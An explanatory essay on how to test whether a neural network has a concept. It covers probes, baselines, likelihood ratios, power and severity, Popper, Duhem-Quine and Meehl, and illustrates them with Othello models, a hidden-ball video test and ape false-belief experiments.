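# Testing whether a learned model has a concept: null hypotheses that can fail

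## What it means to say that a model has a concept

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. No programmer has written down how the trained network, or model, does its task, so researchers have to experiment on it to find out. They often state what they find as a concept claim, such as that a language model represents the grammatical subject of a sentence, or that a video model keeps track of a ball that has rolled behind a screen. The strength of such a claim depends on what else could have produced the same measurements. A rival explanation is a specific account of how the model could get its score without the concept. A test supports the concept claim only if some possible results would have favoured the rival explanation and others would have counted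 against it.

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and every legal move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of moves, with no picture of the board and no rules. Their much-discussed conclusion was that the network nonetheless represents which squares are empty, black or white at each point in a game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, came to the same conclusion about seven language models.

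The claim that a game-playing network has a concept of the board could be false for several reasons. The network might produce legal moves from memorised games. The researchers' instruments might have computed the board from traces of the move list rather than found it in the network. Or the network's internal numbers might encode the board, but that encoding might have no effect on its moves. Each possibility fits some of the evidence offered for such claims, and each requires a different experiment to rule out.

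### Basic terms

As a network turns an input into an output, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. The Othello network produces 512 unlabeled activations per move at each of its eight layers. To look for a representation of the board in them, a researcher trains a probe, a small program that takes activations as input and predicts a chosen property, such as whether a certain square is empty, black or white. A probe can be a classifier, which sorts cases into kinds, or a regressor, which estimates a quantity. The researcher knows the right answers from the rules of the game, trains the probe on some positions and scores it on others. Many probes are linear, which means that they only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results.

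A probe's score measures a correlation. To learn about causes, researchers intervene by changing a model's activations or inputs and observing the effects.

If the claim about Othello is right, the network has a learned world model, meaning that training has given it an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a learned world model in terms of a simple function that maps activations to a simplified state of the world. They also warn that "world model" is used for networks that engineers build to predict what a world will do next. Such a network need not contain a world model in the internal sense.

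### Four senses of having a concept

"The network represents the board" can mean at least four things, which an analogy can help separate. A pupil taking a multiplication test fills a sheet of rough paper while working out the answers. The rough paper corresponds to the activations, and an assistant who tries to name the products from that sheet alone corresponds to the probe.

The weakest claim is that the property is decodable, meaning that the assistant can read the products off the sheet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, expresses the underlying idea as mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If the difference is above zero, X and Y carry information about each other. This standard is easy to meet. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability*,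 a review of how several fields talk about representation, that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The simplest rival explanation is that the assistant never needed the sheet. If half the products on the test happen to be 12, an assistant who always says 12 is right half the time. Similarly, in Othello, always predicting that a square is empty is right about 53 per cent of the time. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that the probe cannot read. Baker and colleagues point out that a decoding test checks two hypotheses at once, one about what information is present and one about its format.

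A model has learned a property if training gave the property a form that it did not already have in the input. The alternative is that the activations merely copy the input, and the probe, a classifier trained to predict the property from the activations, does the computation. Measuring information cannot distinguish these cases, because a network computes its activations from its input, so they can never hold more information about anything than the input does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that, under one mild assumption, the internal word representations of BERT and ELMo, two early language models, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence.

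Processing can change the format of information. The signals that leave the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but no simple decoder can extract it. According to Baker and colleagues, later stages of vision put it into a usable form. So the informative comparison is between a probe on the model's internal states and an equally simple probe on the input. Often the probe on the input can read the property too. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of relations such as that between a country and its capital.

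A model uses a property if its output depends on that property. Suppose a pupil shows flawless working but copies the answers from a memorized list. Reading the working more closely can't rule this out, so the teacher has to change it, for example by replacing a 42 with a 48 halfway through and checking whether the answer becomes 48. The answer has to change in the way the altered content implies, because tearing the sheet in half would also disrupt the results. Yetman illustrates the difference between using an object and using its content with a street map of Toronto, which its owner could use to mop up milk without using any of the information on it.

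Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds that a pattern of activations stands for a property only if it can also misrepresent it, and that such an error should help to explain the model's mistakes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recount a well-known intervention on a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the text was favourable. The network produced negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

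Lastly, a property is general if it holds up in new situations. The rival explanation is that the pupil memorised last year's paper and was given the same questions again, which a perfect score can't rule out. As Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe, one could write a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but it would be unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. The teacher needs to test the pupil on unseen numbers and say which ones, because a pupil may multiply two-digit numbers reliably but be unable to multiply three-digit numbers.

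Generality is also different from success. Yetman asks for robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in the surroundings do not disrupt, and describes a walker who lines up the map's compass rose the wrong way round. The walker gets lost in a consistent way, but clearly has a map. A low score can therefore mean that a model misuses a concept or that it lacks one.

Evidence that a model has a concept in one of the four senses does not always show that it has the concept in the less demanding ones. Scientists have known for decades that activity in a region of the frog's brain mediates the capture of prey, but according to Baker and colleagues they still dispute what that activity represents and in what format. In this case the evidence for use is good even though the decoding is unsettled. Philosophers also disagree about how strict the criteria for a "representation" should be.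 Harding and Yetman both include a causal role in their criteria, while machine-learning researchers commonly apply the word to any intermediate activation. If researchers specify the sense in which they claim a model has a concept, they don't need to settle this dispute, and they can identify which rival explanation to test.

### Null hypotheses and baselines

A null hypothesis is a claim about the tested model, either a rival explanation or a claim of no effect, that the experimenters want their test to be able to refute. One example is "a probe can recover nothing from the Othello network's activations that it could not recover from the move list." Other experiments do not affect whether this is true of that network.

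A baseline is a simpler program or rule that researchers run and score on the same test. For example, the rule "call every square empty" has a score, but it is not a claim about the Othello network that could be true or false. A control is a condition that removes the supposed cause and keeps the rest. The Othello network before training, with the same layers but random numbers in them, is a control for the effect of training. Papers often call this a baseline too, which is harmless as long as the reader can see what was removed.

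Beating a baseline refutes only the null hypothesis that the baseline tests. In the results that Li, Hopkins and colleagues report, a rule that calls every square empty gets 47 per cent of squares wrong, while linear probes on the untrained network get only 27 to 29 per cent wrong, depending on the layer. Training can't explain the difference, because this network had none. A random network preserves some traces of the moves that went into it. Beating the rule therefore refutes the null hypothesis that the activations carry no information about the board, but not the null hypothesis that training added nothing. Testing the second hypothesis requires comparing the trained network with the untrained one.

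To test a null hypothesis, experimenters have to work out what score the model would get if the hypothesis were true. A baseline can supply that score only if it behaves as the model would in that case. Intuition is a poor guide to the score. *Before the Choice* (2026), a framework for studying forward-looking representations in language models, describes a test made of paired predictions, each with two possible answers. The original plan assumed that a model without the relevant information would get both predictions in a pair right at a rate of 0.25, one half times one half. But if the right answers within a pair always differ, a model that guesses by giving opposite answers gets both right half the time. Simulated strategies of this kind reached 0.50, so a model that scored 0.45 on pairs would have looked like a success under the original threshold. The researchers dropped that threshold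 before they collected the data and scored single predictions against 0.50 instead.

It is a mistake to treat a score no better than the null hypothesis predicts as proof that the null hypothesis is true. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends that researchers who report "no effect" also state the smallest effect their test could have detected. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell whether the model lacks the concept or the test was too insensitive to detect it.

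### Fodor's criteria as pass-or-fail tests

In 1998, the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking works by combining symbols, set out five conditions that something must meet to count as a concept. Concepts act as mental causes and effects. They apply to things in the world. They are parts of thoughts and of one another, and a whole gets its content from its parts. People learn many of them. Different people can share the same one. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned four of these conditions into unit tests, which are small checks that software either passes or fails. They left out the condition about learning, reasoning that hardly anyone doubts that modern networks learn concepts.

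The researchers used artificial images in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with smooth edges. They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained on large image collections, and used linear probes to predict the class and the separate features from each network's final activations. To remove a feature, they found the direction in the activations that best separated its values and removed the variation along it. When a test required high accuracy after a removal, they set the threshold at 75 per cent, which they admit is arbitrary.

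| Test | Fodor's condition | What a network must do to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Concepts apply to the world, and people share them | Label images by the defining features, whatever else varies | Passed, with about 98 per cent correct |
| Token of type | Concepts are parts of thoughts | Let a probe for "vertical", trained on some classes, work on the others | Passed, with about 75 per cent in the harder setting |
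| Modular | Concepts are parts of thoughts | Lose a removed feature and keep the other two readable | Largely passed, less steadily in the harder setting |
| Causal | Concepts act as causes and effects | Stop telling apart classes that differ only in the removed feature | All five networks failed |

Networks do less well on the grounding test when an irrelevant feature offers a shortcut. Lovering and Pavlick paired each class with one colour in 99 per cent of its training images, then tested on images where colour did not indicate the class. Pretrained networks fell to about 75 per cent accuracy, still far above the 5.6 per cent expected from guessing. When 150 volunteers saw three examples of each class, their majority answer matched the intended label only 63 per cent of the time. Their mistakes were systematic. For instance, they routinely confused two of the classes because clean and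 fuzzy edges were hard to tell apart. Nobody would conclude from this that the volunteers lack the concept of an oval. Their score is a baseline for accuracy and doesn't show what the networks represent.

The causal failure is the most informative result. After layout was removed, the probes could no longer detect it, yet the networks' labels still distinguished horizontal from vertical far better than chance. In terms of the four senses, layout was decodable and its probes worked on unseen classes, but the experiment found no sign that the label depended on what those probes detected. Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations. The networks may form a separate representation of each whole class and derive the label from that, bypassing the parts. Or the removal may have failed, because the method deletes only what a linear probe can detect, and the reported results come from a single round.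 Further rounds worsened the results for every feature, including those the researchers wanted to preserve. Results from earlier layers were also inconclusive, since the error rate for whole classes was close to what errors on the parts would predict, but the errors occurred on different images. Choosing between the two explanations would require trying the same removal on a network known to build its labels from shape, layout and edge.

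## When a null hypothesis can fail

Suppose a researcher shows a video model 20 short films. At the end of each film a ball lies at one of two cups, and the model has to pick the right cup. The concept claim is that the model keeps track of where the ball is and uses this to answer. The rival explanation is that the model answers from what is visible in the last frame and guesses if the ball is out of sight. The null hypothesis is that the rival explanation is true of this model, and the films can refute it only if four conditions hold:

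1. The null hypothesis predicts something about the tested model's results.
2. The concept claim predicts something different.
3. The test is precise enough to tell the two predictions apart.
4. Nobody revises either prediction after seeing the results.

If the null hypothesis predicts nothing about the tested model, no result can contradict it. "A simple program could pick the right cup too" may well be true, but the video model's score can't test it because it is about a different program. An alternative explanation with no stated limits, such as "the model must be using some shortcut", is similarly hard to contradict. The problem can be harder to notice in comparative claims. In an essay on hypothesis tests for neural networks, the blogger ronakrm points out that apples may have a lot of vitamin C compared with other foods but not compared with other fruits. The claim that one path through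 a language model is important for a task likewise has no null hypothesis until someone specifies which paths it is supposed to be more important than.

### The likelihood ratio

In the first version of the test, the ball stays in view. A model that tracks the ball and a model that only looks at the last frame should both do well. Say that each would be right 90 per cent of the time, allowing for the odd slip, and that the tested model gets 17 of the 20 films right. To see which hypothesis this score favours, the researcher divides its probability under one by its probability under the other:

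likelihood ratio = P(result | concept) / P(result | null)

A ratio above 1 favours the concept claim and a ratio below 1 favours the null hypothesis. Here both hypotheses give a score of 17 the same probability, about 0.19, so the ratio is exactly 1. It would have been 1 for any other score too, and the researcher could have worked that out before showing the model any films. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, measure the value of a planned test by how far its result is expected to move the logarithm of this ratio from zero, in either direction. By that measure, the films with the ball in view have no value for choosing between these two hypotheses.

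In the second version, the ball ends up inside a cup. The concept claim still predicts 90 per cent, but the rival explanation now predicts 50 per cent, because nothing in the last frame gives the answer away. There are 1,140 ways to choose which 17 films out of 20 the model gets right, so

P(17 right | concept) = 1,140 × 0.9¹⁷ × 0.1³ ≈ 0.19

P(17 right | null) = 1,140 × 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.0011

and the ratio is about 175. The same score that taught the researcher nothing in the first version is strong evidence in the second. Every right answer multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and every wrong answer divides it by 5.

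| Films right, out of 20 | Probability if the model guesses | Probability if it tracks the ball | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.000006 | about 1/27,000 |
| 14 | 0.037 | 0.009 | about 1/4 |
| 15 | 0.015 | 0.032 | about 2 |
| 17 | 0.0011 | 0.19 | about 175 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.12 | about 127,000 |

A score of 14 is well above half, but it favours the hypothesis that the model is guessing by about four to one. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would rarely miss six films. A score of 15 fits neither hypothesis well. The model may follow the ball only when the cups don't cross, a third hypothesis the researcher had not planned to test.

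A likelihood ratio of 175 means that the result should multiply the odds in favor of the concept claim over the null hypothesis by 175, not that those odds are now 175 to 1. If the odds were 1,000 to 1 against the concept claim beforehand, they are still almost 6 to 1 against it afterwards.

### Power and precision

We can also judge the score of 17 by how often a guesser would do at least as well. The probability of getting 17 or more answers right by guessing is about 0.0013, which is the one-sided p-value. By a common convention, researchers reject a null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05.

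Suppose the researcher had shown the model only four films. A guesser gets all four right one time in 16, so even a perfect score has a p-value of 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two hypotheses make different predictions about the tested model, but the test is too short for the null hypothesis to fail.

A fifth film brings the p-value for a perfect score down to 0.031, so refutation becomes possible, but a model that tracks the ball and is right 90 per cent of the time gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time. That percentage is the test's power, the probability that it refutes the null hypothesis if a stated alternative is true. With 20 films, refutation requires at least 15 right answers. A guesser reaches that score about 2 per cent of the time and the tracking model about 99 per cent.

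A failure to reject the null hypothesis is stronger evidence for it when the test has more power. With five films, the test misses a genuine tracker 41 per cent of the time, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that the model is guessing. With 20 films, the miss rate falls to about 1 per cent.

### Severity

Researchers calculate power before they have any results. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, wanted a measure that uses the test's actual result. They say a hypothesis H passes a severe test if the data agree with H and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit with H if H were false. In their example, a student's very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that she has mastered the material if a student who had not mastered most of it would hardly ever score so high.

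Severity depends on the claim as well as the test, so one result can support a modest claim but not a bolder one. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives the example of 100 measurements of water temperature that average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of one degree. If the true mean were only 150, the average would have been lower than 152 about 98 per cent of the time, so "the mean is above 150" passes severely. The corresponding figure is 84 per cent for "above 151" and only 16 per cent for "above 153".

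The same calculation works for the cups. A guesser would score below 17 out of 20 about 99.9 per cent of the time, so the claim that the model does better than guessing passes severely. The claim that it is right more than 70 per cent of the time has a severity of 0.89, which falls to 0.59 for "more than 80 per cent" and 0.13 for "more than 90 per cent". A score of 17 therefore doesn't prove that the model reliably tracks hidden balls.

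Severity also reveals a weakness of likelihood ratios, which compare only the hypotheses someone has chosen. Mayo uses an example from van Dongen and colleagues about swans. Seeing a white swan is impossible if all swans are black and likely if 90 per cent are white, so the ratio between those two hypotheses is infinite. But one white swan hardly tests whether the figure is 90 per cent rather than, say, 30.

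With the cups, a model might always pick the one a hand touched last. If that cup held the ball in 17 of the 20 films, this rule would score exactly 17, a result to which the concept claim gives a probability of only 0.19. The ratio of 175 doesn't count against the rule, because it compares the concept claim only with guessing. But the rule also predicts which three films the model gets wrong. A tracking model that makes three errors at random would miss exactly those films with a probability of 1 in 1,140. If the model's errors fall on other films, the rule is refuted without any new films.

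Statisticians disagree about whether severity should affect how researchers interpret evidence they already have. Suppose a team tests a model on ten sets of 20 films and reports only the best score. A model that only guesses has a 19 per cent chance of scoring 15 or more at least once, compared with 2 per cent for a single set. In Mayo's view, this selective reporting weakens the evidence. In the Bayesian approach of van Dongen and colleagues, evidence is the likelihood ratio, called the Bayes factor when each hypothesis makes a single definite prediction. Mayo quotes them as accepting that this ratio does not depend on how severe the test was.

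Van Dongen and colleagues instead value severity for its role in designing the test, because a hypothesis that makes specific predictions can be expected to produce more decisive evidence. In an example they borrow, the forecast "It will rain on three days next month" fits 4,060 of the roughly one billion possible patterns of wet and dry days in a 30-day month, while a forecast that names the three days fits only one. On either view, the researcher with two cups should hide the ball and state the expected scores in numbers. Reporting the number of attempts as well as the ratio would give readers who hold either view what they need.

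### Popper and risky predictions

The idea of a severe test goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. In the lecture *Science* (1957), Popper recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler readily explained it by feelings of inferiority, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper suspected that the earlier cases had been no sounder than this one. Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save the child. Because the theory could explain any behaviour, behaviour that agreed with it was only weak evidence that it was true.

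Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars near the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Observers might have found no such shift. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail. He also held that a theory is better the more it forbids.

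In a footnote, Popper admits that this is slightly oversimplified. About half of the predicted shift also follows from classical physics, if light consists of particles. Deciding between Einstein and that version of Newton therefore required measuring the size of the shift. Mayo treats the eclipse test as a test of whether the deflection exceeds the Newtonian value of 0.87 seconds of arc, which is half of Einstein's. She adds that a stringent estimate of the effect was not available until radio observations of quasars in the 1960s. Even this famous test depended on finding a quantity for which the two theories predicted different values, and on measuring it precisely enough.

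Popper also wrote that admirers of a refuted theory can always rescue it by reinterpreting it after the fact, but that this lowers its scientific status. To see why, suppose the researcher in the cups example doesn't commit to 90 per cent and instead chooses whatever predicted rate best fits the score. A score of 17 then counts as a successful prediction of 85 per cent, and the likelihood ratio rises from 175 to about 223. A score of 8, which is worse than guessing, counts as a successful prediction of 40 per cent, with a ratio of about 1.5 in favour of the concept. With this freedom the ratio can never fall below 1, so no score counts against the claim. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's extreme version of the problem, the hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did", which gives any result a probability of one.

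Revising a hypothesis is a normal part of research. After seeing a score of 15, the researcher might reasonably suspect that the model loses the ball when the cups cross. Testing this idea requires new films, because the researcher got it from the existing ones.

### Duhem, Quine and the supporting assumptions

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued, before Popper, that a hypothesis only predicts anything together with assumptions about instruments, background conditions and other theories. If so, Popper's picture is too simple, because a failed prediction could be due to one of those assumptions rather than the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one of Duhem's examples. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault's experiment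 favoured the wave theory, but Duhem argued that it only showed an error somewhere in the whole set of assumptions that defenders of the particle theory had used. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge. If someone fails to see the brick houses they expected on Elm Street, they could give up their belief about the houses, what brick looks like, or which street they are on.

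This objection applies to tests of neural networks. If the video model gets only 10 of 20 films right when the ball is hidden, it may be guessing. It may also be tracking the ball but confusing "left cup" with "right cup" in the question, or it may be unable to make out small objects in a blurry film. Lovering and Pavlick's causal test was similarly ambiguous because their method for removing a feature may have failed.

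One reply is that researchers can test many of the supporting assumptions separately. For example, the films with the ball in view can't distinguish tracking from looking, but a model that scores 18 on them can evidently see the ball and understand the question. If it then scores 10 on the hidden-ball films, a failure to see the ball or understand the question is a much less plausible explanation. If a model scores 10 on both sets, the results aren't evidence for or against tracking.

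A second reply is that the excuse used to rescue a hypothesis can itself be tested. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated from the discrepancy where an eighth should be, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet was found. Similarly, a researcher who blames blurry films for a low score can test that explanation by predicting that the score will rise with sharper films, and then making them.

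Philosophers also dispute how much follows from Duhem's and Quine's argument. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that it treats whatever is logically possible as reasonable. Someone can always save a hypothesis by supposing that they are hallucinating, but that doesn't give them grounds to do so. The argument does show that a refutation is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Researchers who list those assumptions in advance have less room to blame a convenient one later.

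Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests that general relativity would also have passed, so those tests could not have revealed the errors that relativity later showed. If a severe test has to rule out every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of, then no test of a broad theory is severe. Mayo's answer is to test narrower claims. Supporters of Newton offered many explanations for the eclipse results, several of which fitted the data better than relativity did, and physicists had to refute each one separately. In the cups example, a researcher can likewise refute guessing, and then the last-touched rule, but can't refute "every explanation other than tracking" in a single test.

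### Meehl's complaint about the null of zero

A null hypothesis can also fail too easily. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, observed that psychologists usually test a theory by trying to refute the hypothesis that two groups do not differ at all. He argued that this hypothesis is practically always false in psychology. So many factors influence how quickly a child names colours, for example, that children whose fathers have different religions will almost certainly differ slightly. Meehl and David Lykken had data on 45 miscellaneous variables, including birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, for more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. They found statistically significant relationships in 91 per cent of the pairs of variables.

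If a difference always exists, a sufficiently powerful test will always find it. A theory that predicts only the direction of the difference will then succeed about half the time, even if it is worthless. Meehl compared this to a meteorological theory that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. In physics, a theory usually predicts a particular value, so a wrong theory is less likely to pass as measurements become more precise. Improving an experiment therefore makes the test harder for a physical theory to pass and easier for a psychological one. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), Meehl partly blamed psychology's slow progress on excessive reliance on significance tests.

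The same problem arises in large tests of neural networks. Suppose the video model is right on 50,500 of 100,000 hidden-ball films, perhaps because it slightly prefers the left cup and the ball is there slightly more often. The p-value against exactly 50 per cent is below 0.001, and a careless researcher could report that the model tracks hidden objects. But the concept claim predicted 90 per cent accuracy, and the likelihood ratio favours guessing over that prediction by a factor with more than 21,000 digits.

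One remedy is for the concept claim to predict a definite score, or at least a minimum. Researchers can also decide beforehand how large a difference must be to matter, and let the null hypothesis cover everything smaller. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, call their answer to Meehl the good-enough principle. For the cups, the null hypothesis might be that the model is right at most 60 per cent of the time. A score of 17 out of 20 still refutes this, with a p-value of 0.016, but 50,500 out of 100,000, or 50.5 per cent, does not. Severity calculations similarly show which claims about the size of a difference a result warrants. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* warns that the threshold for calling a severity "high" must depend on the sample size, or the method does not settle on an answer as the sample grows.

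The statistician Gelman (2026), in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .*, agrees that rejecting a null hypothesis nobody believes is a waste of time. But he expects strong, physics-like models of human behaviour to be gross oversimplifications, and recommends building the best model available and replacing it as its failures are found. A reader commented on the post that predicting only the direction of an effect can still be a serious test, as long as the opposite direction is a real possibility.

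Researchers who study neural networks can sometimes make exact predictions more easily than psychologists can. ronakrm describes a test in which researchers replace part of a network with the function they believe it computes. If they are right, the network's errors should not change. Because the researchers' own claim predicts zero difference, more precise measurement makes the test harder to pass, as in physics. ronakrm acknowledges that exact equality is unlikely in practice, so the researchers have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate.

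A null hypothesis of no effect can also be exactly true of a computer program. Meehl's argument depends on the many influences that link the features of a person's life, but a program's designer can sometimes remove all such influences. For example, suppose two films show a ball in different positions early on but have identical last frames. If a model receives only the last frame, the ball's earlier position cannot affect its output.

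### A baseline that always scores 50 per cent

A test of whether a language model understands who does what in a sentence might contain pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". For each sentence, the model must decide whether the dog is the chaser. The obvious rival explanation is that the model uses only word counts, meaning which words occur and how often. To represent this explanation, the researcher trains a baseline that receives only these counts.

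The two sentences in a pair have identical word counts, so the baseline receives the same input for both and gives the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other. It therefore scores exactly 50 per cent on any collection of such pairs, regardless of how the researcher trains it.

The null hypothesis is that the tested model uses only word counts. If that is true, the model must score 50 per cent, as the baseline does. Nothing else in the design forces the tested model to score 50 per cent, so the comparison is not rigged, even though the baseline could never have scored higher. If the tested model scores 95 per cent, the null hypothesis has failed. The balanced pairs make the null hypothesis's prediction exact, which is what Meehl admired in physics, and the researcher can work out that prediction from the design without running the baseline.

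The prediction is even stricter for whole pairs. A model that uses only word counts and always gives the same answer to the same input can never get both sentences in a pair right. A guesser that gives the two sentences opposite answers, like those simulated in *Before the Choice*, would often get both right. Both score about 50 per cent on single sentences, so scoring whole pairs distinguishes explanations that the usual accuracy score cannot.

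Refuting the word-count hypothesis still leaves others. A model could get every pair right with the rule that the first animal mentioned is the chaser. To test this, the researcher can add pairs such as "It was the cat that the dog chased" and "It was the dog that the cat chased", for which the rule is always wrong. If half of the pairs have this form, the rule also scores 50 per cent overall, and the tested model can again do better.

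Suppose the researcher instead uses a baseline program that receives only a random serial number for each sentence. It also scores about 50 per cent on new sentences. But the tested model never receives the serial numbers, so it can't be using them, and beating this baseline rules out no explanation that anyone had reason to believe. Trott, in *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, gives the comparable example of an experiment that would refute the hypothesis that an anvil and a feather are equally likely to break a glass cup, but would teach nobody anything.

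The two baselines get the same score for similarly trivial reasons, so a researcher can't tell from the score which comparison is useful. The researcher has to ask what the tested model would be doing if the baseline explained its performance. With word counts, the model would be ignoring word order, but with serial numbers the question has no clear answer. The same question applies to controls in which researchers train a probe on shuffled labels.

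### The concept claim must be able to lose

Refuting a null hypothesis supports the concept claim only if the test could also have failed to refute it. Trott describes the ideal as an experiment in which every possible result is informative because it counts against one of two competing theories. The biophysicist John Platt called this approach strong inference. The films with the hidden ball come close to this ideal, since scores of 15 or more favour tracking and scores of 14 or less favour guessing.

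That protection disappears if the researcher takes a low score to mean that the model has the concept but did not use it this time. The original claim was that the model tracks the ball and uses its position to answer. A score of 10 is strong evidence against that claim, because a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would almost always score higher. The researcher may still believe that the ball's position can be decoded from the activations, but that is a different claim, which the film scores do not test.

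How much a low score counts against the concept claim depends on how strong the claim is and how long the test is. Suppose the model gets three out of five films right. A model with 90 per cent accuracy would do better than that 92 per cent of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence against such high accuracy. But an accuracy of 70 per cent is still entirely possible, because a model that accurate would do better only 53 per cent of the time.

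The test should also rarely reject the rival explanation when that explanation is true. Suppose the ball makes its cup tilt slightly and the researcher hasn't noticed. A model that answers only from the last frame could then be right 90 per cent of the time. The researcher, still expecting 50 per cent from such a model, would reject the rival explanation about 99 per cent of the time even though it is true. The published p-value would be correct for a model that guesses, but this model uses the tilt. To catch the mistake, the researcher can train a separate program on last frames alone and score it on the hidden-ball films. If it scores well above 50 per cent, the last frames reveal where the ball is, and the researcher has to fix the cups before testing the model again.

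## Explanations that can absorb any result

A tilting cup is a useful rival explanation because a researcher can test it by straightening the cups and seeing whether the score falls. Many other explanations of a model's successes and failures don't identify anything a researcher could change to test them. Psychologists faced this problem in animal research decades before anyone tested a language model, and their arguments about it are the most developed.

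### Mind-reading in animals

Theory of mind, or mind-reading, is the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, wanting and believing to others. The hardest cases involve false beliefs, because the observer has to expect behaviour that doesn't fit the facts. In an experiment published in 2016, great apes watched films in which an actor saw an object hidden in one of two places. Someone took it away while he was gone. When he returned and approached the two places, the apes looked at the one where he must have thought the object still was, although they knew it wasn't there.

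An ape with no idea of belief could do the same by following the behavioural rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman had proposed such a rule in 2005 to explain similar results with infants.

*On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling . . .* (Penn and Povinelli, 2007) defends a general version of this objection, as do other sceptics. An ape can't see beliefs, so it has to predict what an actor will do from visible cues such as open eyes, a turned back or a closed door. A mind-reader would use the closed door to infer a mental state ("he didn't see it move") and predict the behaviour from that, while a behaviour-reader would predict it directly from the door. So a rule linking the same cue to the same behaviour can also account for any success that mind-reading explains. According to *Inference and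 Error in Comparative Psychology* (Halina, 2015), the sceptics infer that the mind-reading hypothesis lacks support as long as such alternatives are available, which means that the usual experiments can't provide evidence of mind-reading even in principle.

The argument shows that some rule will always fit, not that any particular rule does. "Some rule about observable behaviour" excludes nothing, which is also the problem with "some shortcut". Halina replies that the experiments support mind-reading and not alternatives such as behaviour-reading. This is a good answer to a rule that someone makes up after seeing the results, but a weaker one to Perner and Ruffman's rule, which was published eleven years before the ape experiment and predicted the apes' looks just as well as mind-reading did.

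### The goggles experiment

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to separate the two hypotheses. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that differ in colour and finds that it can see through only one pair. Later it watches somebody else wearing one of the pairs. The animal has never seen how others behave in these goggles, and nothing about the wearer shows whether they can see, so it can work this out only from its own experience with the goggles.

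The infant experiment that inspired *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, by Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, used blindfolds instead of goggles. Half of the 36 infants, all aged 18 months, learned that a blindfold was opaque. The other half had a trick blindfold that looked identical but that they could see through. All then watched the same film, in which a puppet puts a toy in the left-hand box, a woman puts on a blindfold, the puppet takes the toy away, and the woman uncovers her eyes. She should reach to the left if she couldn't see through the blindfold, but has no reason to prefer either box if she could. In the opaque group, 14 of 18 infants looked left first, compared with 6 of 18 in the trick group (p = 0.018).

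Kano and colleagues tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape learned at close range whether a cloth barrier was opaque or see-through. From further away the two kinds looked the same. The apes then watched a film in which an actor sees an object go into one of two boxes and then hides behind the barrier. An ape-like character moves the object to the other box and finally carries it off. The actor comes out and reaches between the boxes for six seconds. During the reach, 17 of the apes looked at neither box. Of the other 30, the 13 that had learned the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object, while the 17 that had learned it was see-through showed no clear preference.

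The difference in looking time had a p-value of 0.033, but the apes' first looks did not differ between the groups (p = 0.46). With two measures, chance alone can produce at least one p-value below 0.05 up to 10 per cent of the time. The researchers had a reason to trust looking time more, since it had given steadier results in earlier studies, but the evidence is still modest.

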